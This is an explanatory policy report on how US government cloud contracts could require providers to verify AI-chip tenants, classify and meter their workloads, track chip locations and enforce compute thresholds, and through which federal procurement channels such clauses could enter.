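# Using government cloud contracts to set rules for AI computing power

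## The government as a customer of the companies that own the AI chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers usually count it in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Compute governance means using control over compute, or knowledge of who has it, to pursue policy aims for AI. Governments already do some of this routinely. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations, and the US, Britain and the EU fund computing centres for researchers outside the big technology companies.

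Governments are also large buyers of computing. US agencies store files and run software on servers owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The same companies own a large share of the world's AI chips and rent many of them to private AI developers. A government could use its position as a customer to obtain promises about how the companies rent out those chips.

### From the designer to the tenant

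Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the processors in Vera Rubin, its current generation of AI hardware, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Server makers mount the processors in racks. Cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out their computing power, buy the racks and supply the electricity, cooling and fast networking that thousands of chips need to work as one machine. In August 2026 Nvidia named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the firms already running Vera Rubin racks. CoreWeave and Nebius are specialist AI clouds, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips.

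The last party in the chain is the tenant, a private customer that rents computing power from the provider. An AI developer, for example, might rent ten thousand of these processors for three months. Its engineers connect remotely, load their data and code, and start a job that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The provider keeps the hardware running, meters the use and bills the developer. When the lease ends, the developer keeps the trained model and the provider rents the processors to another customer.

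"AI hardware customer" can mean the provider, which buys the chip, or the tenant, which rents it. *Segment Information*, part of Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 25, 2026, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Both groups include cloud providers and AI model makers. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion, but Nvidia attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from them to end customers in the United States and Europe. A duty to "know your customer" would therefore require Nvidia to know who buys its chips, and Microsoft to know which developers rent them. Conditions in a cloud contract concern the relationship between provider and tenant.

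OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given fleet. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, out of roughly 6.1 million for the five leading developers it follows. Together the two firms used close to half of the total, though the estimates have wide error ranges (1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI).

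Rules in government cloud contracts are harder to apply to AI developers that run on their own company's chips, because no separate cloud provider can enforce them. Google would have to police its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Meta uses its computing power mainly for itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) anticipated this problem and argued that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its own use "internal". Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

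Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta are established sellers of cloud services to the US government, which is why people see government contracts as a possible way to set rules for AI compute.

### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware, and credits T. Hwang with an early version in 2018. The argument starts from the importance of compute. The amount that developers use to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, and more compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models. The paper then names four properties that make compute easier to control than the data,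 algorithms and people that AI also requires.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, a notable size in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. By the end of 2025, OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts in total, so power use and facilities have become harder to hide, at least for the largest developers.

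Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever physically possesses a chip can stop others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed, because ideas are so easy to copy.

Computing power is quantifiable because one can count chips and multiply by their speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one reporting requirement for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and another for any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster right at the second threshold, running at full speed, could train a model at the first threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so training would take longer. A regulator can make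 this calculation without seeing the developer's code.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Besides TSMC and ASML, Sastry and colleagues point to Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when they wrote, and to the handful of companies that dominate cloud computing.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the weak spot in the argument, which is that satellite images and power bills can locate a data centre but cannot show whether a tenant is training a dangerous model or sorting photographs. Finding that out requires looking at how customers use the machines, and the cloud provider is the obvious one to do it because it already meters their use for billing. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss requiring providers to establish who their customers are and report very large uses of compute.

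Heim and colleagues examine how cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. Governments already use other private firms similarly: airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks keep records and watch for laundered money. There are far fewer cloud providers able to host frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, than there are banks. Each typically serves several AI companies, so governments would have few firms to supervise. Most of the duties Heim and colleagues propose would rely on information that providers already hold, such as billing records and basic technical data.

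Controlling compute gives a government only partial control over AI. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms steadily lower the amount needed for a given result. A narrow model trained on biological data may be dangerous even if its training uses a small fraction of the compute of a frontier model, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. Stolen or openly released models can run on modest hardware that no one would notice. Sastry and colleagues also warn about privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power in whoever controls access, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated. They do not collectively endorse the policy options they describe. The nineteen coauthors, five of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation, disagreed about which options would be desirable.

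### The proposal

Under this proposal, a government would require any company that sells it cloud services to accept a duty concerning AI chips. This is called a procurement condition, a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. Suppose the Defense Department invites bids for ordinary data storage. The winning bidder might also have to promise to find out who is behind any customer that rents more than a set number of AI chips, or to report very large training runs. Those customers would sign nothing with the government and might never learn of the clause. Only the provider would be bound, and it would have to weigh the value of the government's business against the cost of policing its other customers. The condition would reach private customers only if it covered the provider's whole business, not just the servers it runs for the government.

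Rules on how agencies themselves buy and use AI differ from this proposal, though they share its vocabulary and often appear in the same documents. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets many of them. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) instructs agencies on how to acquire effective and trustworthy AI at a reasonable cost. The clause on safeguarding AI systems that the General Services Administration released in March 2026 grew out of the same concern with what the government buys. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, called it the first acquisition clause specifically about AI systems. If an agency buys a chatbot, these rules apply to the chatbot but not to a start-up that rents fifty thousand chips from the same provider.

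In 2024 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that earlier White House guidance dealt mainly with agencies' own purchase and use of AI and hardly at all with risks that private actors create. It suggested that OMB consider its legal authority over federal awards. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI that year, says that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but it lists conditions on federal funding among the more promising of the government's existing powers.

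### Where the idea comes from

Most proposals for shaping AI through government purchasing target something other than cloud tenants. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schoemaker (2024) argues that federal suppliers should follow standards for managing AI risk, and uses cybersecurity as his model. In the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of writing security standards, which the executive branch then made binding on suppliers through purchasing rules. Companies had to comply to compete for the more than $760 billion in contracts that the government awards each year. According to Schoemaker, companies often apply such requirements to their commercial business too, and NIST's framework has become a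 de facto standard around the world.

Procurement is attractive for compute governance because the rules in a government contract might spill over into the provider's private business. A company that has built secure systems for the Pentagon may well save money by using them for all its customers, and it can advertise the result. But checking customers, or refusing them, loses sales, so there is much less reason to expect a provider to do this in its private business unless the contract requires it.

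Schoemaker also describes setbacks in defense contracting. The Defense Department at first let suppliers certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit of nine contractors found them missing many required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then planned to require inspections and certification before awarding any contract. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, it cut the number of suppliers facing outside audits from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker concluded that the government should sort AI systems by risk and save expensive audits for the risky ones, with third-party auditors doing much of the checking and officials making the final decision. Frontier compute may be an easier case than the one he studied, because so few providers can host it.

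Eyre, in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University, examined government purchasing as a competition problem. Agencies that want AI depend on three dominant cloud companies and, behind them, on Nvidia, so careless buying could entrench the firms that already lead. Eyre proposed putting pro-competition terms in the contracts. One would forbid a provider from favouring its own AI business over the other businesses that buy its computing. Another would ban egress fees, the charges customers pay to move their data to a rival cloud, either across all of a cloud contractor's business or at least in its federal contracts.

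These terms are much closer to a compute condition than anything in Schoemaker, because they reach a vendor's business model and its dealings with private customers. Eyre anticipated the objection that an agency should specify the product it is buying and leave the seller's business alone. Eyre replied that a provider that treats its customers neutrally also gives the government a fair price, now and at the next contract. Eyre also expected the terms to spread. If every bidder has to attest that it follows a rule, losing bidders may adopt the rule too so they can compete next time.

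The price argument does not easily justify a compute condition. An agency can say that a ban on discriminatory pricing helps it get good value for its money, but it is harder to explain how the agency's storage gets cheaper or better when the provider investigates a private tenant. Someone defending a compute condition would probably have to appeal to security and show that an unvetted tenant on a shared network endangers the government's own systems. The two agendas also conflict somewhat, since Eyre wants providers to treat customers alike while a compute condition may require them to turn some away. However, Eyre objected to arbitrary exclusion, and refusing a tenant under a published rule need not be arbitrary.

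By 2026 the discussion had shifted to AI developers. On May 11 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to help with cyberattacks had alarmed officials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body within NIST, already reviewed some new models, but only under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The group wanted to require developers to complete an evaluation before release, and receive approval, to be eligible for federal contracts.

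The group proposed to cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute for training frontier models in the previous twelve months, and those with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Affiliated companies would count together so that a developer couldn't split itself up to stay under the thresholds. The group set the thresholds in dollars rather than computing operations because a model's abilities now also depend on the software that developers build around it, and it expected any threshold based on a model's own characteristics to go out of date. The group acknowledged that the next administration could reverse an executive order, so it also asked Trump to work with Congress on a statute.

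This scheme gives cloud providers no role, but they would be useful to it. Their invoices show whether a tenant has spent $100 million. The sanction also affects only developers that want federal contracts, so one that sells solely to private customers could ignore it. A condition on providers would cover that developer in any data centre whose owner does business with the government.

This literature contains no example of an existing contract clause that governs how private tenants use AI chips. The cybersecurity rules cover suppliers' own systems. Eyre lists presidential orders going back to 1941 that barred contractors from discriminating against workers by race, or required them to follow wage and price limits or give paid sick leave. Those orders do affect how a company runs itself, but they concern its employees and prices. The closest American attempt to reach tenants through their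 provider was Executive Order 14110, under which the Commerce Department began writing rules to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers at frontier scale. The rules would have applied to US providers whether or not they sold anything to the government, because Biden was acting as a regulator, not as a buyer. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

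## What a condition could require of cloud providers

Heim and colleagues give the most complete list of duties that a government could write into such a clause, though they wrote it for regulators. Cloud providers would secure AI models against theft, keep records, verify who their tenants are and what they run, and cut off tenants who break the rules. Reporting any of this to the government is a separate duty. A provider could keep records and release them only under a warrant, or it could be required to notify officials whenever a tenant starts a very large training run. That choice probably matters more to tenants than the rest of the clause, because the provider already holds most of the information.

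### Security and records

Providers already guard their buildings, update the firmware on their machines, keep tenants' work separate and run firewalls. Tenants protect their own data and decide which of their staff get access. Heim and colleagues think this arrangement stops opportunistic attackers but almost certainly fails against state-backed hackers, who have good reason to steal a frontier model. A security clause would therefore require stronger protection at any site able to train one. A possible template is FedRAMP, the US programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them and sets stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The provider would learn nothing about its tenants by complying. The government could also justify the clause as any customer could, since the same provider may store government files.

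A record-keeping condition would require little extra work, because providers already store names and billing details, the hardware each tenant ordered, the hours of use, and the power and network traffic of each cluster, a group of machines that work together. They need these records to send invoices, catch fraud and maintain the machines. The condition would add a minimum retention period and probably a common format, so that after an accident or an attack investigators could trace a model back to whoever trained it. Providers would collect no new information, but tenants could no longer count on them to delete their records.

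### Identity checks

A cloud provider already has customers' legal names, government identity documents, bank accounts, tax numbers and the internet addresses from which people log in, but a determined customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers follow the example of banks, which investigate high-risk customers more closely and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them. The aim is to find the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately controls the customer. Checking every small business with a cloud account this way would be expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

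The US Commerce Department now expects data centres abroad to check who owns their customers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released a rule on November 16, 2026, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips overseas that they cannot import. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule looks at where the tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau also expects the supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer the supplier's questions, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign, according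 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule is too new for anyone to know how well these checks work. They are also simpler than the checks a compute condition would need, because they mainly have to establish which country a tenant belongs to. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 likewise covered only foreign customers. A condition meant to catch dangerous AI development would have to cover American tenants as well, and a provider could confirm that a company in Ohio is independently owned without learning anything about what it is building.

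### Workload classification

To find that out, the provider would have to classify the tenant's workload (the computing job it runs). The main categories are training a new model, refining an existing one, running a finished model for users (inference), and work unrelated to AI, such as climate simulation, which can use the same chips.

The size of a tenant's order is already a strong sign of whether it is training a large model. A tenant that rents tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely to be doing so than one that rents fifty. The chips' activity is another sign. During a big training run, they tend to work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already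 collect this kind of data to tune their services.

Under one proposed procedure, a provider lists the hardware setups it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short. The provider records how known jobs behave on each setup and uses the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. Any tenant that wants one of those setups must then pass an identity check and declare what it will run. The provider compares the declaration with the classifier's result and investigates if they don't match or the result is inconclusive.

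The classifiers do well in research settings. Some trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a commercial cloud. If a provider tests 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are reportable training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about fifty of the other jobs. Roughly five of every six reports to the government would then be wrong.

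Those experiments didn't involve tenants who were trying to cheat, either. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates classification as deployable now in cooperative clouds, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against AI jobs that tenants disguise as other work. Disguising a job would probably slow it down. Classifiers would also need regular retraining, because new algorithms change what a normal training run looks like.

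Classifying workloads would show the provider when a developer starts and finishes a large run, and something about how the developer spreads the work across chips. This information is sensitive if the provider competes with the developer, as Google does with Anthropic. Large providers can already see much of it, so the clause would mainly need to forbid them from using it for anything but compliance.

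### Compute accounting

Compute accounting estimates how much computing a tenant has done, whatever the purpose. In its simplest form the provider multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The provider can take the other three numbers from its invoices and hardware specifications, but has to assume or measure utilisation.

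A 90-day training run using the 10^26 operations in Biden's order would need about 38,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 34% utilisation. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. At 34% utilisation it averages 336 trillion, so one chip completes about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

Heim and colleagues use the same 90 days and 34% utilisation, and get around 60,000 H100s. Their footnote gives no speed per chip, but their result implies about 630 trillion operations per second, which is 64% of the H100's rated peak. They may have assumed a lower speed or allowed for some other loss, but there is no explanation in the footnote. At the full rated speed, 60,000 chips would take 90 days only if utilisation were about 22%.

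The Commerce Department's November rule can be used to check the chip speed. It measures capacity in "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 therefore has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, close to the TechCrunch estimate of about 750 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So 38,000 looks like the better answer on the stated assumptions.

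A contract clause would have to set a utilisation percentage or require measurement, because utilisation can determine whether a tenant crosses the threshold. A tenant that rents 30,000 H100s for 90 days performs 7.8 × 10^25 operations at 34% utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.15 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and providers can also estimate activity from memory traffic, data moving between machines and, less precisely, electricity use. Tenants might object because detailed readings could reveal something about their code.

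The result is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. A tenant that has used 10^26 operations may have trained one large model or a hundred small ones, or may have used them all to answer users' questions. But a provider can rule out most of its tenants this way without looking at their work.

The table converts four thresholds into numbers of H100s. One comes from the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The conversions for the two thresholds set in total operations assume a 90-day run at 34% utilisation.

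| Threshold | What it counts | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, November 2026: 12 million TPP | Capacity that certain foreign-owned tenants can use | 750 |
| EU AI Act: 10^25 operations | Total used in training a model | 3,800 |
| Biden's order: 10^26 operations | Total used in training a model | 38,000 |
| Biden's order: 10^20 operations per second | Peak speed of a cluster | 101,000 |

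A tenant with 750 H100s would need more than twelve years to reach 10^26 operations. The Trump administration's threshold for tenants tied to China is therefore far lower than the one Biden set for training runs.

### Splitting a run

A tenant that wants to avoid attention can break a large run into pieces, as money launderers break up deposits to stay below the amount a bank must report. The simplest way is to open several accounts with one provider. Identity checks should catch this if they trace each account to its beneficial owner, because the provider can then add up usage across the accounts.

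Splitting a training run across several providers is harder to detect. Developers routinely save the state of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. A tenant could rent 38,000 H100s from one provider for 45 days, save the model, and finish training on 38,000 chips at another. Each provider would count 5 × 10^25 operations, half the reporting threshold, so neither would have anything to report.

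This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. Each provider in the example can see that the tenant is computing fast enough to pass 10^26 operations within 90 days, even though the tenant leaves after 45. If the clause required a report on any tenant using more than 10,000 H100s at once, a tenant that stayed just below the limit and moved from provider to provider would need almost a year to reach 10^26 operations. Some tenants might accept that delay, but a year is a long time for a company racing its competitors.

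A rate limit does not catch a tenant that uses several providers at once. Four providers could each rent it 9,600 H100s for the same 90 days, and none would see more than a quarter of the total or a rate above the limit. Until recently, splitting a training run this way would have been impractical, because the chips exchange so much data that they had to sit close together. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

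Providers already meter, and sometimes bill for, traffic between a tenant's machines and outside data centres, so they could look for heavy use. Otherwise they would have to pool their figures, and a contract with one provider cannot require the others to do so. The government would need the same clause and reporting format in every large provider's contract, and someone to add up the numbers. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Egan and Heim that providers track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold. At 34% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 83 million H100-hours, so a warning at one quarter of that threshold would come at about 21 million.

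The Commerce Department has addressed part of the problem by counting capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. This works well enough for sites with one owner, but it will be less useful against a tenant who rents from unrelated firms that know nothing about each other.

### Limiting or cutting off access

Providers already suspend accounts routinely. Heim and colleagues describe milder measures, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of chips a tenant can use, or slowing its work during an investigation. A provider could also hold back a large cluster until the tenant proves that it has notified the government of its plans. The provider would learn nothing from this beyond what it had learned from the earlier checks.

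Providers would find it much harder to block a particular model, because they can't tell which model a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. In practice, a clause could restrict customers but not models.

The things providers lack are mostly administrative. They would need written rules for when a tenant loses access, a channel to the officials responsible, and a way for tenants to appeal. Appeals matter a great deal given the classifier's error rate, since a developer that loses its chips halfway through a training run could lose weeks of work and a lot of money. Providers may also be too lenient. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon has to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues worry that such pairs would gain from colluding on false reports, which is an argument for outside audits.

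### Conditions on the chips themselves

The duties described so far all rely on records that the provider writes itself. A clause could also require hardware features that give the government some evidence of its own.

Location checks are the most advanced. Modern AI chips can prove their identity by signing a message with a secret key. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how to use this to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip less than 750 kilometres away. If smugglers moved a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Malaysia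 would take at least 17 milliseconds. They could make the chip look farther away than it is, but they couldn't make it look nearer without copying its key.

Tracking AI chips this way looks inexpensive. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that it would cost less than $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers around the world. Alphabet reportedly already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

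In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the checks, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the bill would also accept inspections or sworn statements in place of signals from the chip. CSET concluded in September that signals were the cheapest option.

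CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported on November 30, 2026 that Nvidia would require some specialist AI clouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, for Commerce Department audits. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Days later, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law at that point, and its text allowed either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

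Location checks would help a procurement condition only a little. Amazon knows where its own data centres are, and knowing that a chip is in Virginia does not show who is renting it. The checks would be more useful for confirming that a provider has declared all its chips, or for monitoring chips it places in other companies' buildings abroad. The Chip Security Act also would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.

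Attestation lets an outsider verify which firmware a chip is running. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then send a signed report, which a government could use to confirm that a provider's chips are genuine and run approved firmware.

Governments would also like chips to count their own operations in a way the owner can't alter, which would remove most of the guesswork from compute accounting. The H100's existing counters don't meet this need because Nvidia built them for debugging and their readings pass through firmware. Ansari found no functional prototype of a tamper-resistant meter and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips in use would have one. A contract signed in 2027 could therefore require location and identity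 reports, but not a tamper-resistant meter.

### What confidential computing hides and proves

Confidential computing lets a tenant run its work in a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, where the provider cannot read the code, data or model. The provider can still see how many chips the tenant rents and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much traffic goes in and out. It could therefore still carry out the identity checks and use the basic formula for compute accounting, but it would have less information for classifying workloads if the sealed area also hid detailed readings from the chips.

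A tenant could prove specific facts about its computation without revealing anything else. The hardware signs a statement that a particular program ran on particular data and produced a particular result. A developer might show that it had run a required safety test, had not trained on a forbidden dataset, or had kept its total compute below a threshold. Without these signed statements, a provider could verify such claims only by reading its tenant's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. Providers promise not to look unless they have permission, need to keep the cluster running, or face a legal order.

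None of this is ready for a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. Ansari writes that confidential computing does not yet work across several AI chips at once. Ansari's source is an earlier paper, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation of chips, so this limit may not apply to the newest hardware. Security is a more lasting concern. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older version of the technology for ordinary processors, and attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside a sealed area from its power use or timing.

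For now, a clause could reasonably require tenants to declare what they are running and let them support the declaration with a signed proof where the hardware allows it. Requiring proof for every large run would be premature.

### Whether training compute still tracks risk

Each duty needs a compute threshold above which it applies to a tenant. Most proposals base the threshold on the number of operations used to train a model.

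Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and one of them works with PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, so they have a stake in thresholds that work. They argue that officials can act on compute before the model exists, whereas tests of a finished model cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for. To keep up with better algorithms, they suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier models' performance on a broad set of tests using less compute, but they don't specify which tests to use.

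By their reasoning, the threshold should fall over time, but others want it to rise. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, with periodic reviews. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more developers each year.

One side wants to raise the threshold over time so that the burden stays on the few companies at the frontier, while the other wants to lower it so that the same abilities stay under supervision as they come to need less compute. The thresholds that would serve these aims move apart quickly. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations today, the same amount the leading developers use, and better algorithms halve that requirement every year. In two years the ability will take 2.5 × 10^25 operations, while the leading developers, doubling their compute every six months, will be using 1.6 × 10^27. A threshold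 that rose with the leaders' compute would by then be 64 times too high to cover the ability.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. Ansari lists four ways to do this, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified: refining an existing model with a small amount of extra training, transferring abilities from a bigger model to a smaller one, enlarging a model after its first training run ends below the threshold, and letting a finished model use more compute each time it answers a question.

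Cloud providers are better placed to track some uses of compute than a regulator that asks developers for training totals. Their invoices include the compute a model uses to answer questions and the extra training of an enlarged model, so a clause that counted everything a tenant used would cover both. Small refinements and some transfers between models look like thousands of harmless jobs, and a compute trigger would catch them only if it were low enough to include most of a provider's AI customers.

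The Commerce Department's November rule counts the capacity that a tenant can use instead of training totals, with an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. This is simpler and much harder to evade, but it works partly because the rule also depends on nationality. A limit of 750 chips for every tenant in America would cover a great many firms that pose no danger.

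Ansari and Al Ramiah et al. argue from trends in compute and algorithms, and did not measure how well training compute predicts harm. Their arguments support using a threshold to choose which tenants to examine, but not to measure how dangerous those tenants' models are. The threshold would also have to change often. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. A procurement clause could refer to a figure that an agency publishes and revises, since a number written into a five-year contract would be out of date well before the contract ended.

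## How a condition enters a federal contract and how far it reaches

US agencies can put a clause about AI chips in seven places, including the rulebook for nearly all federal purchasing and one official's judgement about one bidder. The times in the table are approximate.

| Entry point | Who decides | Time | Public comment | Cloud services it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR clause | FAR Council | One to several years | Yes, but an urgent rule can take effect first | Those that executive agencies buy under new or renewed contracts |
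| Agency supplement | The agency | Often years | Yes | Those that the agency buys |
| Class deviation | Agency head or delegate | Weeks | Usually none | Those that the agency buys under the affected contracts |
| Schedule contract | General Services Administration | Weeks to months | Usually optional | Those that agencies order from the schedule |
| Individual solicitation | Contracting officer | One purchase | None, but bidders can object | The winning bid |
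| FedRAMP approval | FedRAMP, its board, OMB and any sponsoring agency | Months to years | FedRAMP invited it for its 2026 changes | Those that handle unclassified federal information |
| Responsibility judgement | Contracting officer | Part of one purchase | None | Those in the contract at stake |

### Rules that cover many contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US federal purchasing. According to the Federal Register's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2026), the FAR Council consists of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (part of OMB), the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA. Federal law normally requires the Council to publish a significant rule for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect, unless the need is urgent.

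The Council is now rewriting the whole FAR under an April 2025 order from President Trump to keep only what statutes or efficient purchasing require. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the Council proposed new text for 20 parts of the FAR in June 2026 and for 16 more in September, allowing 30 days for comments each time. A last set is still to come.

The proposed rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) would make a compute clause easier to remove if it had no statute or presidential order behind it. Trump wanted such clauses to expire after five years. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the Council instead proposes to ask the public periodically whether to drop them. They would stay in force until the Council removed them through a new rule.

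The Council would also have to apply the clause to commercial services, which agencies buy under a shorter list of clauses. Cloud computing is a commercial service because providers sell it to the public. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, notes that the FAR does not define cloud computing. Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies the auditors examined said outdated FAR rules made it harder to buy. Whoever drafted a compute clause would need to define cloud computing.

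Agencies can add their own rules in supplements to the FAR. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed one that would make its suppliers disclose foreign ownership, control or influence. It would cover unclassified contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Proposes Implementing Rule for FOCI Review Expansion for Unclassified Contracts*. The department took comments until July 6 and expected the rule to affect more than 37,000 businesses, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). These ownership checks resemble the ones a compute condition would need, but the department would run them on its own suppliers, not on the suppliers' customers. Congress had ordered the checks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, and the department took more than six years to propose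 a rule.

A class deviation, an agency's authorisation to depart from the standard purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts, is much faster. Under the FAR's section *1.404 Class deviations*, the head of a civilian agency or a senior delegate can approve one after consulting the chair of a council of civilian agencies. An agency that expects to need the deviation permanently should propose a change to the FAR. The Agriculture Department's *401.404 Class deviations* lets its senior procurement executive skip the consultation in urgent cases and inform the chair afterwards.

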